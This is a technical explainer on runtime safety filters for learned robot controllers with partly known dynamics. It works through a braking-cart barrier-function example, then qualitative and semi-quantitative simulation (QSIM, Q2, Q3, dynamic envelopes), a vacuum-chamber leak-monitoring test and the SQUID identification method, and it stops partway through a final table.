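# Runtime safety bounds for learned robot controllers when the robot's dynamics are only partly known

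## The problem: limiting a controller when the robot cannot be predicted exactly

A learned controller is a program that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands and gets its behaviour from training rather than from rules written by an engineer. It may be a neural network trained to imitate human demonstrations, or one trained by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. Such controllers now fold laundry and assemble boxes, but nobody can prove in advance what a large one will command in every situation. To limit the controller anyway, engineers put a much simpler program, called a safety filter, between it and the motors. Many times a second, the filter checks whether the robot could still be kept safe after carrying out the command the controller proposes. If so, the filter passes the command to the motors unchanged; otherwise, it alters the command or substitutes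 a safe one.

The check predicts how the robot will move, so it needs a model of the robot's motion, and no such model is exact for a physical robot. For example, tyres grip less on a wet floor, and an arm moves differently when it holds a full bottle than when it holds an empty one. One answer is to bound the unknown part of the motion and build the filter on those bounds. Whether this protects a real robot depends a good deal on where the bounds come from.

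The idea is older than its use with neural networks. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the unreliable controller, and the system could take over without diagnosing what was wrong with him. This also makes the approach attractive for learned controllers, because checking the filter gets no harder as the main controller grows more complicated, and engineers need not repeat the check each time they retrain that controller.

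### The controllers on today's robots

Most learned robot controllers in 2025 and 2026 start from demonstrations, an approach that *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes as the dominant paradigm. The best-known family is the vision-language-action model, a network trained on images and text from the web and then trained further to output robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) groups these models by architecture. Some are a single network, while dual systems pair a slow network that interprets the scene with a fast one that produces the motion. In hierarchical designs, a high-level model sends a human-readable output, such as a written subtask or a drawn path, to a separately trained low-level controller. World-action models, a newer family, predict both the action and what the cameras will see next.

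The British company Humanoid used reinforcement learning in simulation to train a wheeled humanoid, which then moved containers in a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen. According to Verdict's *Siemens trials Nvidia-powered humanoid robot for factory logistics*, the robot made 60 container moves an hour for more than eight hours, with a pick-and-place success rate above 90%. That rate is respectable for logistics, but it is of little use to a safety engineer because it doesn't show what happened in the failed attempts.

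Many vision-language-action models compute at a few hertz, while the robot needs commands at tens of hertz. To fill the gap, the model usually outputs a chunk of future commands at once, and the robot works through them. By the time the robot reaches the last commands in a chunk, the observation behind them is old. A filter can catch a stale command by checking it against the present state, but only if the filter runs faster than the model. Kadam and Parsa also review evidence that some models with near-perfect benchmark scores fail after small changes to the scene, so a high score should not be accepted as a safety argument.

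### State, command and what is left over

The filters described here work on the robot's state, not on the network's internals and usually not on camera images. The state is the list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, from which one can predict what the robot does next. The command is what the controller can set at each moment, such as a motor torque. The dynamics are the rule for how the state changes, given the present state and the command.

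Suppose a cart is rolling towards a wall at 2 m/s. Its state is its distance from the wall and its speed, and its command is an acceleration or a braking effort. A command takes 0.1 s to have any effect. The engineers know only that full braking slows the cart at a rate between 2 and 4 m/s².

Measuring the brakes would remove some of the uncertainty, but brake pads wear, the load changes from trip to trip, and friction depends on the floor. Flying robots are also subject to wind, and robots that touch things are subject to contact forces that change abruptly with a few millimetres of position. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field, represent all of this as one extra input to the dynamics, the disturbance, which covers wind, motor wear and modelling error. They add that an exact rule may not exist for the state that the engineers chose. For example, if the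 temperature of the brakes matters and the state leaves it out, the cart can start twice from the same state, receive the same commands, and stop in two different places.

A more detailed model is sometimes a good alternative, but Hobbs and colleagues caution that building one can become exhausting and that it may even predict worse than the simple model it replaced. The other option is to keep the simple model and bound its error. The interval from 2 to 4 m/s² is an enclosure, meaning a set that contains the true but unknown value if the stated assumptions hold. An enclosure can also be a pair of curves with the unknown function between them, or a qualitative model that gives only signs and increasing or decreasing relations.

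### How the filter uses the enclosure

The cart travels 0.2 m during the delay. Braking from speed v at deceleration a takes a further v²/(2a), which is 0.5 m with the best brakes and 1 m with the worst. So the cart needs between 0.7 m and 1.2 m to stop. A filter that has to be correct for every value in the interval must use 1.2 m as the stopping distance.

Suppose the filter runs ten times a second, the cart is 1.5 m from the wall, and the learned controller commands it to hold its speed of 2 m/s. After one more cycle at that speed, the cart would be 1.3 m from the wall. The worst brakes need 1.2 m to stop it, so the filter allows the command. On the next cycle, holding speed would leave the cart 1.1 m from the wall, too close for the worst brakes to stop it in time. The filter rejects the command and applies full braking from 1.3 m. The cart stops at least 0.1 m short of the wall, or 0.6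 m short if the brakes are good.

This small calculation contains all the parts of a safety filter. A monitor checks the proposed command by predicting where the robot could end up under a backup controller. Engineers trust the backup controller, here full braking, to keep the robot safe when it starts from some set of states. The rule for intervening in this version is a plain switch from one controller to the other.

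When the dynamics are uncertain, the filter needs the reachable set, which contains every state the robot could be in at a later time, rather than a single predicted path. Half a second after the brakes take hold, a cart with the best brakes has travelled 0.7 m since the command and stopped. With the worst brakes, it has travelled 0.95 m and is still moving at 1 m/s. Programs often store such a set as a box, which here combines every distance from 0.7 to 0.95 m with every speed from 0 to 1 m/s. The box is quick to compute with, but it includes impossible combinations, such as a distance of 0.7 m with a speed of 1 m/s. Conservatism is how much larger an enclosure such as this box is, or how much stricter a filter built on it is, than the robot's true dynamics require. Here some of it comes from the interval for the brakes and some from the shape of the box.

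Filters cannot check an endless future step by step, so they rely on an invariant set, which is a set of states that the robot can stay in forever if it is suitably controlled. To account for the delay, let s be the distance that will remain when a command given now takes effect. The cart's invariant set is then every combination of s and v with s ≥ v²/4. From the edge of that set, full braking at 2 m/s² stops the cart exactly at the wall, and any stronger braking takes it further inside the set. Hobbs and colleagues obtain a curve of the same form for a car with a maximum deceleration of 1. They stress that some states are unsafe even though nothing has gone wrong yet. For example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour can no longer avoid hitting it.

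Hsu and colleagues prove the general result, which requires two conditions. First, the monitor approves a command only if the backup controller could keep the robot safe afterwards for every disturbance in the assumed set. Second, whenever the backup's own command would pass this check, the filter lets through only approved commands. If the robot starts in a state where the backup's command passes, it will then stay safe whatever the learned controller proposes. The proof is by induction. Each approved step ends in a state from which the backup still works, so the backup can take over if no further step is approved, though it may never have to run. One of their examples, a robot in an unmapped building, is close to the cart. The robot refuses any command after which it could not stop within the space it has already seen to be free.

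A filter can store its safe set as a formula that engineers derived beforehand, as with the cart, or it can simulate the backup controller in every cycle. Simulation works for robots too complicated for a formula, and it is easy to update when the model changes. But a simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs, so an error in the dynamics model affects the prediction of a long recovery manoeuvre more than that of a short one.

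### Correcting the command as little as possible

Switching to full brakes is crude. If the learned controller keeps commanding high speed near the edge of the safe set, the filter may switch on and off many times a second. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter, and mention worn actuators and jolted passengers among its effects. One remedy is to latch the backup so that it stays in control until the robot meets a release condition. Another is to change the command only as much as safety requires, which most engineers do with a control barrier function.

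A control barrier function, written h(x), assigns a number to each state x. The number is zero or more on the safe set and negative outside it. The filter limits how fast the number may fall. In each cycle it chooses the command u nearest to the learned one such that

∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u + w) ≥ −α(h(x)) for every disturbance w in the assumed set W.

In the bracket, f(x) is what the robot does by itself, g(x)u is the effect of the command, and w is the unknown remainder. Their sum is the rate of change of the state, and multiplying it by the gradient ∇h(x) gives the rate of change of h. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so h can fall quickly far inside the safe set but is not allowed to fall at the edge, where h is zero.

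For the cart, let u be the commanded acceleration, with u = −3 m/s² for full braking, and let w lie anywhere between −1 and +1 m/s², so that full braking slows the cart at 2 to 4 m/s². Take h = s − v²/4. The rate of change of h is −v − (v/2)(u + w), and the worst case is w = +1, which weakens the braking most. With α(h) = h and a speed of 2 m/s, the condition reduces to u ≤ h − 3. When s is 4 m, h is 3 and the cart may hold its speed but not accelerate. When s is 2 m, h is 1 and the controller must command at least 2 m/s² of braking. At 1 m, only full braking satisfies the condition. The filter intervenes gradually, but much earlier than the switch did. A steeper α delays the intervention. With α(h) = 3h, the cart may hold 2 m/s until s is 2 m. Hobbs and colleagues describe the choice between an early, gentle correction and a late, abrupt one as a common trade-off in designing such filters.

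The form of an enclosure can also add unintended conservatism. In the worked case, w is a separate term, so the model allows a coasting cart to gain speed at 1 m/s², which does not happen on a level floor. The engineers were unsure only of how strongly the brakes act. An enclosure that scaled the error with the braking effort would be tighter when the cart brakes lightly, but its formula would be slightly more complicated.

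The requirement "for every w in W" means infinitely many conditions. *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Freire, Jafarpour and Nicotra, 2026) replaces them with a single condition that uses the smallest value of the disturbance term over W. When W is an interval, a formula usually gives that value directly, as it did for the cart. When W is a shape with flat faces, it is enough to check the corners. If the limits on the command are also straight-sided, the resulting problem is a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly and reliably.

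Leaving w out is risky. As early as 2016, Xu, Tabuada and colleagues studied how perturbing the equations of motion affects barrier functions, in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*. In a simulation in *Robust Control Barrier Function Design for High Relative Degree Systems* (2024), an agent with a standard barrier filter ran into an obstacle whose motion the filter had no information about, while an agent with the worst-case version kept clear. A less strict approach allows disturbances to push the robot somewhat outside the set but bounds how far. Freire and colleagues grant that this is generally less conservative, but object that even small violations may be unacceptable where safety is critical.

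Finding h took one line of school mechanics for the cart, but for most robots it is a research problem, and each general method has a limitation. One method computes a safety value for every state (the worst future safety margin under the best possible control) and uses it as the barrier where it is a smooth function of the state. According to Hsu and colleagues, the standard numerical solution is limited to about six continuous state variables. An arm with seven joints has fourteen, a position and a speed for each joint. Algebraic methods mostly need polynomial dynamics. Barrier functions that a neural network learns from data cover more kinds of robot, but usually without a formal guarantee. Methods that simulate a backup controller need a lot of computation while the robot is running.

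### When the floor is wet

On a freshly mopped floor, the cart brakes at 1.5 m/s², which is outside the interval. It then needs 0.2 + 1.33 = 1.53 m to stop, 0.33 m more than the "guaranteed" limit of 1.2 m. A cart that begins its emergency stop at that limit hits the wall at 1 m/s, half its original speed.

The monitor and the backup worked as designed and the proof was correct, but the cart still hit the wall because the theorem covers only disturbances inside the assumed set. Hsu and colleagues argue more generally that a safety guarantee sets out the conditions under which a system will avoid a given class of failures, and that it is a mistake to read it as a claim of absolute safety. Assessing any such system therefore requires examining the enclosure and its assumptions. The cart example raises five questions.

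The bound may come from a data sheet, a derivation from physics, or the lowest value measured in brake tests. If all the tests took place on a dry floor, running more of them does not make the lowest result a better bound for wet floors. The source of the bound also determines what kind of guarantee is possible. A robust guarantee covers every disturbance in the set. Under a probabilistic guarantee, the robot avoids failure with probability at least 1 − δ, for some small chosen δ. This guarantee holds only if the disturbances in service follow the same distribution as those in the data.

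An enclosure that allows any next state is certainly true, but it is useless. For the cart, widening the enclosure so that the worst-case deceleration falls from 2 to 1 m/s² raises the stopping distance to 2.2 m, and lowering it to 0.5 raises the distance to 4.2 m. At zero, no distance is long enough, so the cart is safe only if it never moves. Too wide an enclosure can also trigger interventions that aren't needed, and people may respond by switching the system off. In a study of Auto GCAS that Hobbs and colleagues cite, one pilot thought that a single false intervention would probably lead pilots to do so. The system's designers had test pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From those runs, the designers derived a rule that an intervention with less than 1.5 seconds to spare does not count as a nuisance.

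The robot must compute the bound and run the check in time, since at 2 m/s every extra 0.1 s of computing adds 0.2 m to the stopping distance. A slow method with tight bounds can therefore be worse than a fast method with loose ones. The computation is harder if the bound changes while the robot works, because the safe set must then change too. *Safety on the Fly* (2024) lists efficiently constructing a barrier function at run time, for new dynamics and disturbance assumptions, among the major open challenges.

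A limiter can keep the robot safe only if a safe action remains. The cart can stop and stay stopped, but a fixed-wing aircraft needs a backup such as a circle it can fly indefinitely. Even for the cart, full braking is safe only if the load does not topple and nobody is walking close behind. The requirements for Auto GCAS put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of "prevent collisions", and they forbid the automatic pull-up during aerial refuelling. With a barrier filter, if the disturbance may be stronger than the brakes, no command u satisfies the condition, and the program has to do something that its proof does not cover.

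If the bound is false, the cart can detect the error by measuring its own deceleration, for example 1.5 m/s² where the interval allowed no less than 2. But it takes this measurement while braking at the limit, when the spare distance is already gone. Braking lightly four metres earlier would have revealed a worn pad, which brakes weakly at any pressure, but not the wet floor, because a slippery surface behaves like a dry one until the wheels begin to slide.

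## A vacuum chamber: bounding functions from qualitative reasoning

The cart's engineers were unsure of one number, the braking rate, which they could enclose in an interval. Often the unknown is a whole function. An engineer may know that drag rises with speed, or that a motor gives less torque as it heats up, without having a formula for either. In the 1980s, researchers in qualitative reasoning, a branch of artificial intelligence, wrote programs that make predictions from such knowledge. De Jong (2004), in the review *Qualitative simulation and related approaches for the analysis of dynamic systems*, traces the idea to everyday reasoning, such as predicting what happens when a bath fills from an open tap. Later versions also used numbers, which let them enclose the motion of a system whose equations contain unknown functions.

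### Landmarks and increasing functions

QSIM, the most widely used of the programs, goes back to work by Kuipers (1986). Its input is a qualitative differential equation, a model that gives only signs, orderings and increasing or decreasing relations. One example is a tank with a tap above it and a hole in the bottom. Water flows in at a constant rate c. More water in the tank raises the pressure at the hole, so the outflow increases with the amount of water, A. The model is A' = c − f(A), where A' is the rate of change of A and f is some function in M+, the class of smooth functions whose slope is positive everywhere. (M− is the matching class of decreasing functions.) The engineer can write this model without knowing the shape of the tank or the size of the hole.

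The quantities don't need numbers either. Each has a short, ordered list of landmark values, which are names for the levels that matter. For the water in the tank, these are zero, FULL and infinity. At any moment, QSIM records whether the amount is at a landmark or between two neighbouring ones, and whether it is rising, steady or falling.

To simulate the tank, QSIM first lists everything each quantity could do next. The list is short because quantities change continuously. An amount rising between zero and FULL can keep rising, level off, or reach FULL, but it cannot jump past FULL or start to fall without first being steady for an instant. QSIM then deletes every combination that contradicts the model. For instance, if the inflow is constant and the outflow is rising, the net flow must be falling. For a tank that starts empty, three behaviours remain. The water settles below the brim,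 settles exactly at the brim, or reaches the brim while still rising and overflows.

### Full coverage and its price

QSIM starts from all possible continuations and deletes only those it has shown to be contradictory, so the remaining list contains every real behaviour, whatever the exact function f is. Kuipers (2001), in *Qualitative Simulation*, calls this the Guaranteed Coverage Theorem. The list is an enclosure of behaviours, but it does not yet give numerical bounds.

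The list may also contain behaviours that no real system could show. De Jong gives the example of a weight on a frictionless spring, for which QSIM predicts that the swings may shrink, grow or stay the same. Only the last is possible, and an engineer can remove the other two by adding conservation of energy to the model as a constraint. But no set of additions will remove every spurious behaviour from every model. Say and Akın proved this in 2003 by showing that a program that listed all the real behaviours and no others could also decide whether any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution, which mathematicians had already shown no program can do.

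Spurious behaviours make a safety argument more conservative but don't invalidate it. As Kuipers points out, the theorem supports claims about all behaviours but not claims that some behaviour exists. "The tank never overflows" is a claim about all behaviours, so if the tank doesn't overflow in any listed behaviour, the real tank won't either. If it does overflow in one, the engineer learns little, because that behaviour may be spurious.

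The length of the list is a worse problem. When an upper tank drains into two lower ones, the left one may settle before the right one, after it or at the same moment, and QSIM lists all three cases. Three lower tanks can settle in 13 different orders, counting ties, and four can settle in 75. QSIM also branches repeatedly when the model doesn't determine whether a quantity is rising, steady or falling, as with the acceleration of a damped spring at certain stages of its swing. Kuipers argued in 2001 that grouping such behaviours together had, in principle, dealt with this growth in branches. Three years later, de Jong still expected large systems to remain intractable without some numerical information. De Jong's view is more convincing for robots, because seven joints speeding up and slowing down at once can produce many orderings, much as parallel tanks do, and a safety filter has only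 milliseconds to go through the list.

### Intervals and envelopes

A semi-quantitative model adds the available numerical bounds to the qualitative differential equation. It assigns an interval to each constant and landmark, and an envelope to each unknown function, which is a pair of known curves that enclose the function. Engineers often have these bounds already, because data sheets and handbooks give tolerances and bounding curves.

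Q2, a 1988 extension of QSIM, passes these intervals through the equations of each behaviour. *SQsim* (Kay, 1998) shows the calculation for a single tank. The inflow is between 20 and 30, the tank is full at some amount between 80 and 100, and the outflow is between 8√A and 10√A, where A is the amount of water in the tank. When the tank is full, the outflow is therefore between 8√80 ≈ 71.5 and 10√100 = 100. The net flow is between 20 − 100 = −80 and 30 − 71.5 = −41.5, so a full tank would be emptying. Q2 therefore deletes the behaviour in which the tank overflows, which requires a positive net flow at the brim, and the one in which the water settles at the brim, which requires a net flow of zero. It keeps the behaviour in which the water settles lower down.

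Q2 has two weaknesses. First, its interval arithmetic ignores whether two quantities are the same. If x lies between 1 and 2, then x − x is zero, but subtracting the interval from itself gives everything from −1 to 1. Second, Q2 relies on the mean value theorem between two events, such as the start of filling and the moment the water settles. The theorem says that the change in a quantity equals the elapsed time multiplied by some rate between the first and the last. When the events are far apart, this gives only a single range for the whole period between them. For a filling tank, that range runs from empty to the highest possible final level.

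Q3 inserts extra moments between the events, a method that *Qualitative and quantitative simulation* (Berleant and Kuipers, 1997) describes in detail. The paper's main example is a rocket fired straight up at 3,000 to 3,300 m/s, far below escape velocity. QSIM lists one behaviour in which the rocket falls back and two in which it escapes. Q3 rules out both escapes by inserting a single moment, 1,000 seconds after launch. If the rocket were still climbing then, it would have risen at most 3,300 km, and even at that height gravity slows it by 4.27 m/s every second. Gravity would therefore have reduced its speed by at least 4,270 m/s, which is more than its launch speed, so it cannot still be climbing.

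After 50 insertions and some other refinements, Q3 placed the top of the flight between 470 and 646 km. The exact formula for this rocket gives 493 to 607 km. Berleant and Kuipers prove that the error has two parts, one proportional to the initial uncertainty and the other to the longest time step. Inserting more moments shrinks only the second part, and each insertion takes computing time.

### Equations for the bounds themselves

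In *Numerical Behavior Envelopes for Qualitative Models*, Kay and Kuipers (1992) constructed ordinary differential equations whose solutions are the bounds, instead of cutting time into smaller boxes. They called these solutions dynamic envelopes. Each variable has a lower and an upper curve over time, and its true value stays between them.

The first step is to write down the smallest and largest rates of change that the model allows for each variable. A short table of rules gives these bounds mechanically. In the table, L stands for a lower bound, U for an upper bound, and p and q for any parts of an equation.

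| Expression | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| p + q | L(p) + L(q) | U(p) + U(q) |
| p − q | L(p) − U(q) | U(p) − L(q) |
| p × q, both positive | L(p) × L(q) | U(p) × U(q) |
| p ÷ q, both positive | L(p) ÷ U(q) | U(p) ÷ L(q) |
| increasing function of p | lower curve at L(p) | upper curve at U(p) |
| decreasing function of p | lower curve at U(p) | upper curve at L(p) |

The method also depends on a rule for any variable that appears in the equation for its own rate of change. For that variable, both L and U stand for the bound being computed. In the tank equation A' = c − f(A), the lower bound on A describes the slowest filling, so it combines the smallest inflow with the largest outflow possible when the tank contains exactly the lower-bound amount. This is sufficient because the true amount can fall below the lower curve only by first touching it, and at that moment the two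 amounts are equal. Without this rule, the table would evaluate the outflow at the upper bound of A, since a fuller tank drains faster.

Each of a model's n variables yields two equations in this way. Kay and Kuipers call these 2n equations the extremal system. It contains no unknowns, so a standard numerical solver can simulate it.

Their theorem is that if every lower curve starts at or below the true value and every upper curve starts at or above it, the curves stay on those sides for all later times. A true value would have to touch its bound before crossing it. At the first moment any value touches a bound, for example its upper one, all the other variables are still within their bounds. The upper curve is then rising at the highest rate the model allows for a system in that position, which is at least the rate at which the true value is rising, so the true value cannot cross it. The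 case of exactly equal rates needs more care, and Kay refers to proofs by other mathematicians for it. Because the argument compares rates at a single instant, it also covers a constant that drifts within its interval. This is useful for robots because wind and friction usually vary.

### Two tanks

Kay and Kuipers illustrate the method with two tanks, A and B. Tank A drains into tank B, and tank B drains away through an outlet of the same kind:

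A' = c − f(A)

B' = f(A) − f(B)

Suppose that the inflow c is between 9 and 11 litres a minute and that the outflow f(x), also in litres a minute, lies between 0.8x and 1.2x when a tank holds x litres. The rules then give four equations, with "lo" for the lower curves and "hi" for the upper ones:

A_lo' = 9 − 1.2 A_lo

A_hi' = 11 − 0.8 A_hi

B_lo' = 0.8 A_lo − 1.2 B_lo

B_hi' = 1.2 A_hi − 0.8 B_hi

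If both tanks start empty, tank A holds between 5.2 and 7.6 litres after one minute, and tank B between 1.7 and 3.9. The bounding curves settle where their rates are zero. Tank A's lower bound settles at 9/1.2 = 7.5 litres and its upper bound at 11/0.8 = 13.75. Tank B's settle at 0.8 × 7.5/1.2 = 5 litres and 1.2 × 13.75/0.8 ≈ 20.6.

Without the rule about a variable's own bound, tank A's equations would be A_lo' = 9 − 1.2 A_hi and A_hi' = 11 − 0.8 A_lo. A high upper curve would then push the lower curve down, and a low lower curve would push the upper one up. In the long run, the gap between them would grow by a factor of about 2.7 every minute.

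Tank A's computed envelope ends at exactly the correct steady range, 7.5 to 13.75 litres, but tank B's ends 2.5 times as wide. The true steady range is the same for both tanks because, once the water levels are steady, each tank loses as much as it receives, so both outlets carry the same flow c.

The extra width arises because the flow out of tank A appears twice in the model, once as A's outflow and once as B's inflow, and the method bounds each separately. On the upper curves, tank A loses 0.8 × 13.75 = 11 litres a minute while tank B receives 1.2 × 13.75 = 16.5, which is 5.5 more than A loses. On the lower curves, tank A loses 9 litres a minute and tank B receives only 6. Neither could happen in real tanks, since there is only one pipe between them. This is the same as the x − x problem, except that the unknown is a function rather than a number.

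Kay suggests rewriting such models so that the repeated function cancels. With z = A + B for the total water, the second equation becomes z' = c − f(z − A), which no longer contains the flow between the tanks. The envelope for the total settles at 15 to 27.5 litres, which is exactly right, whereas adding the two original envelopes would give 12.5 to 34.4. But bounding tank B alone now requires subtracting tank A, which gives 1.25 to 20 litres. The upper limit is slightly better than before, but the lower one is much worse. So the rewriting helps if the safety limit concerns the total, but not if it concerns the second tank.

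The older methods can tighten the bounds further. Every rate is zero in the steady state, and Q2 can use this to recover the correct range of 7.5 to 13.75 litres for tank B. Qualitative reasoning also shows that tank B's level never falls when the tanks fill from empty with a constant inflow to the system. Before the level could fall, tank B's inflow and outflow would have to become equal. At that moment its outflow would be steady and its inflow still rising, because tank A is still filling, so its net flow would be rising. But a net flow that has just fallen from a positive value to zero cannot be rising. Tank B therefore never exceeds its final level, so we can cut off its upper curve at 13.75 litres, which the curve passes after about 2.9 minutes.

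Kay's program SQsim makes these combinations automatically. The dynamic envelopes usually give tighter bounds early on, while Q2 often gives tighter bounds near the end. Each method's bounds contain the true behavior, so the overlap of those bounds does too.

### The pump-down test

Kay and Kuipers tried dynamic envelopes on a model of a vacuum chamber of the kind used to make semiconductors. Pumping down such a chamber can take several hours, and a fingerprint left on it during servicing can badly impair its performance. Technicians normally wait for the pressure to settle before comparing it with the expected value, so they lose those hours if a seal is leaking.

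Comparing the pressure with a prediction during pumping would reveal a leak sooner, but an exact prediction was not available. Gas molecules stick to the chamber walls and later come off, which is called sorption. At high vacuum, the gas coming off the walls strongly affects the pressure, and Kay and Kuipers noted that there was no practical theory of it. Kay later added that the equations are so nonlinear that a small error in the model can greatly change the predicted behaviour.

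Their model has two variables, the amount of gas in the chamber and the amount on the walls. The pump's speed increases with pressure and lies between two curves made of straight segments. Molecules hit the walls at a rate that rises with pressure. The fraction that sticks falls as the walls fill up, and it lies between two exponential curves. The wall area is between 13,100 and 14,500 cm², and the walls start with 1.36 to 1.50 × 10²¹ molecules on them. Kay and Kuipers based these figures on a book about vacuum production by Pierre Duval. They entered the rate at which gas leaves the walls as a single straight line, without upper and lower bounds, so the enclosure doesn't allow for any error in this rate, even though it is part of the process that lacked a theory.

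The model has two versions, a normal one with no leak and one in which air enters through a leak with a conductance between 0.001 and 0.01 litres a minute. In both versions, the amount of gas falls and then levels off, at a higher value if there is a leak. QSIM cannot distinguish them while the pressure is still falling, because the two behaviours have the same qualitative shape. Q2 cannot either, because it gives both versions the same box. The dynamic envelopes of the two versions stop overlapping after 4 minutes.

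Kay and Kuipers tested the method with a simplified form of MIMIC, a monitoring program that compares measurements with several models and rejects the models that don't fit. They gave it one pressure reading a minute from a simulated gasket leak. With dynamic envelopes, the program detected the leak after four measurements. With Q2 alone, it needed nine, and it detected the leak only because the two models differ qualitatively once the pressure has become constant.

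Because the readings came from a simulation, the result shows how soon two predictions separate if the bounding curves are correct, but not that the pressure in a real chamber stays between them. That would depend on Duval's data, on the straight line for gas leaving the walls, and on the model leaving nothing out. Kuipers calls this last condition the closed-world assumption, and it applies to every model of this type.

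The task was also limited to monitoring, so the program never adjusted the pump. It detected a leak when measurements fell outside the normal model's envelope, which showed that the model's enclosure was false. A safety filter that makes the same discovery has already relied on a wrong prediction, as the cart's filter did on the wet floor. A filter therefore needs much better grounds for its bounding curves than a leak detector does, though it can also use measurements to narrow the curves as it runs.

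### When the envelopes diverge

Kay and Kuipers report several limits of the method. If the model is only weakly constrained, the extremal system can be unstable even when the real system is stable, and the bounds are then useful only for a limited time. With a very weak model, the envelopes may lie partly outside the boxes from Q2. In the vacuum test, the lower curve of the normal model was looser than Q2's limit, so the monitoring program used the overlap of the two. The envelopes bound only the values of the variables, so their shape need not match that of any real behaviour. For example, a lower curve may turn downwards while the true quantity keeps rising.

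The bounds can be unstable even when the model is exact. Kay's simplest example is a frictionless oscillator, x' = v and v' = −x, where x is the position and v the speed. The lower curve for the speed depends on the upper curve for the position, and the upper curve for the speed depends on the lower curve for the position, so the gaps in position and speed each grow at a rate equal to the other. Suppose the gaps start at 1 mm and 1 mm/s. After one full swing, which takes 6.3 seconds, the true uncertainty in position is back at 1 mm, but the computed gap is more than half a metre.

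Something similar happened when Kay simulated a chemical reactor with exact parameters and a very narrow range of starting states. The envelopes stayed tight near one of the reactor's steady states, but near another they spread rapidly after about time 20, because ignoring the links between upper and lower bounds had turned the reactor's stabilising feedback into destabilising feedback. Qualitative knowledge again helped, because the concentration can only rise once it has passed its minimum. SQsim applied this rule to the lower curve, which made the final envelopes much narrower.

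The curves are as tight as possible when the lower curves depend only on one another, as do the upper curves, and no uncertain function or constant occurs in two places in the model. A chain of tanks would qualify if the law for every outlet were known exactly and only the inflow were uncertain, but a swinging arm or a springy leg behaves more like the oscillator.

How much this divergence matters for a safety filter depends on how far ahead the filter must predict. In half a second, the oscillator's gap grows only from 1 mm to about 1.6 mm, and a filter can restart its prediction from a new measurement every cycle. Envelopes that diverge later do no harm for a cart that brakes to a standstill in about a second, but they are not enough to prove that an aircraft is safe if its backup manoeuvre is to circle indefinitely. Later work on interval predictors, including one for a platoon of vehicles,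 focuses more on keeping the predicted bounds stable.

A smaller gap in the guarantee is that the theorem applies to the exact solution of the extremal system, which the solver only approximates. Kay relies on the solver to keep this error small, and notes that one could instead use a solver that encloses its own rounding errors. The error hardly mattered in the pump-down test, but a filter that relies on the last few centimetres of stopping distance would have to include it in the bound.

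## Narrowing an envelope with measurements, and finding it false

Bounding curves from a handbook have to cover every pump of a given type, so they are usually wider than any one pump requires. Measurements of that pump can narrow them. Engineers usually choose a formula with a few adjustable numbers and find the values that best fit the measurements. Least squares, the most common method, minimises the sum of the squared errors and returns a single model. *Semi-Quantitative System Identification* (Kay, Rinner and Kuipers, 2000) describes a program, SQUID, that instead starts from all the models that a semi-quantitative model allows and discards only those that the data contradict. The remaining models still form an enclosure, but a smaller one. If none remain, the original enclosure was false.

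### One reading from one tank

Considered on its own, tank A from the two-tank example has an inflow c of 9 to 11 litres a minute and an outflow f(x) between 0.8x and 1.2x. After the level has settled, a gauge accurate to 0.2 litres shows 10 litres, so the true amount is between 9.8 and 10.2 litres. Because the level is steady, the outflow equals the inflow and lies between 9 and 11 litres a minute.

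Since f is increasing, the outflow at 9.8 litres is at most the outflow at the true level, so f(9.8) ≤ 11. For the same reason, f(10.2) ≥ 9. The old curves allowed f(9.8) to be as high as 11.76 and f(10.2) as low as 8.16.

Because the outflow never decreases as the level rises, the reading also bounds the outflow at nearby levels. The outflow cannot exceed 11 at any level below 9.8 litres, which lowers the upper curve between 9.17 and 9.8 litres, where 1.2x was above 11. It also cannot be less than 9 at any level above 10.2 litres, which raises the lower curve from there up to 11.25 litres. Beyond those points the old curves were already tighter.

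The reading limits f over a wider range of levels if the engineer also knows that f is concave, meaning that it rises less and less steeply, as it does for a straight-sided tank with a hole in the bottom. Because f is concave and an empty tank has no outflow, the ratio f(x)/x never increases with x. So f(x) is at most 1.13x at every level above 9.8 litres and at least 0.88x at every level below 10.2 litres. Kay and colleagues saw a similar effect in a tank whose true outflow was 3A. Without knowledge of the curvature, the data narrowed the envelope only close to the measured levels. Adding that knowledge and a range for the tank's capacity lowered the upper limit on the predicted level from 5 to 3.6.

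Even so, the forecast for the litre tank's next filling is still anywhere from 7.5 to 13.75 litres, because the inflow may be different. If the inflow is certain to stay the same, the engineer can treat h = f − c as one unknown function, which Kay and colleagues call collapsing the uncertainty. The reading then gives h(9.8) ≤ 0 ≤ h(10.2), so the tank will always settle between 9.8 and 10.2 litres. Collapsing is attractive for robots too, because braking force divided by mass is easier to bound than either quantity alone, but the combined bound becomes false when the load changes.

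### From noisy readings to fewer models

Because real readings are noisy and the system is rarely steady, SQUID first turns the readings into a trend. It fits a straight line inside a sliding window and labels the stretch as rising or falling only if the slope differs from zero by more than 3.5 standard deviations. If it goes too long without a clear result, it also tries a wider window. It draws a box between a rise and a fall that is big enough to contain the peak. A neural network designed for monotonic functions fits an upper and a lower curve around each rising or falling stretch.

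SQUID then compares the trend with the simulated behaviours, starting with the test that needs the least computation. It checks the order of rises and falls, then the times and heights of the peaks, and finally whether the measured and predicted curves overlap. If a behaviour passes all three tests, SQUID keeps the overlap and works backwards through the equations, as in the tank example, to narrow the constants and the bounding curves.

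Kay and colleagues illustrate this with an object thrown upwards at an unknown speed between 20 and 60 m/s. They simulated noisy height readings for a true speed of 50 m/s, which gives a peak of 127.6 m.

| Readings used | Launch speed (m/s) | Greatest height (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 to 60 | 0 to 183 |
| 30 | 35.2 to 60 | 89 to 168 |
| 80 | 35.7 to 59.8 | 112 to 134 |

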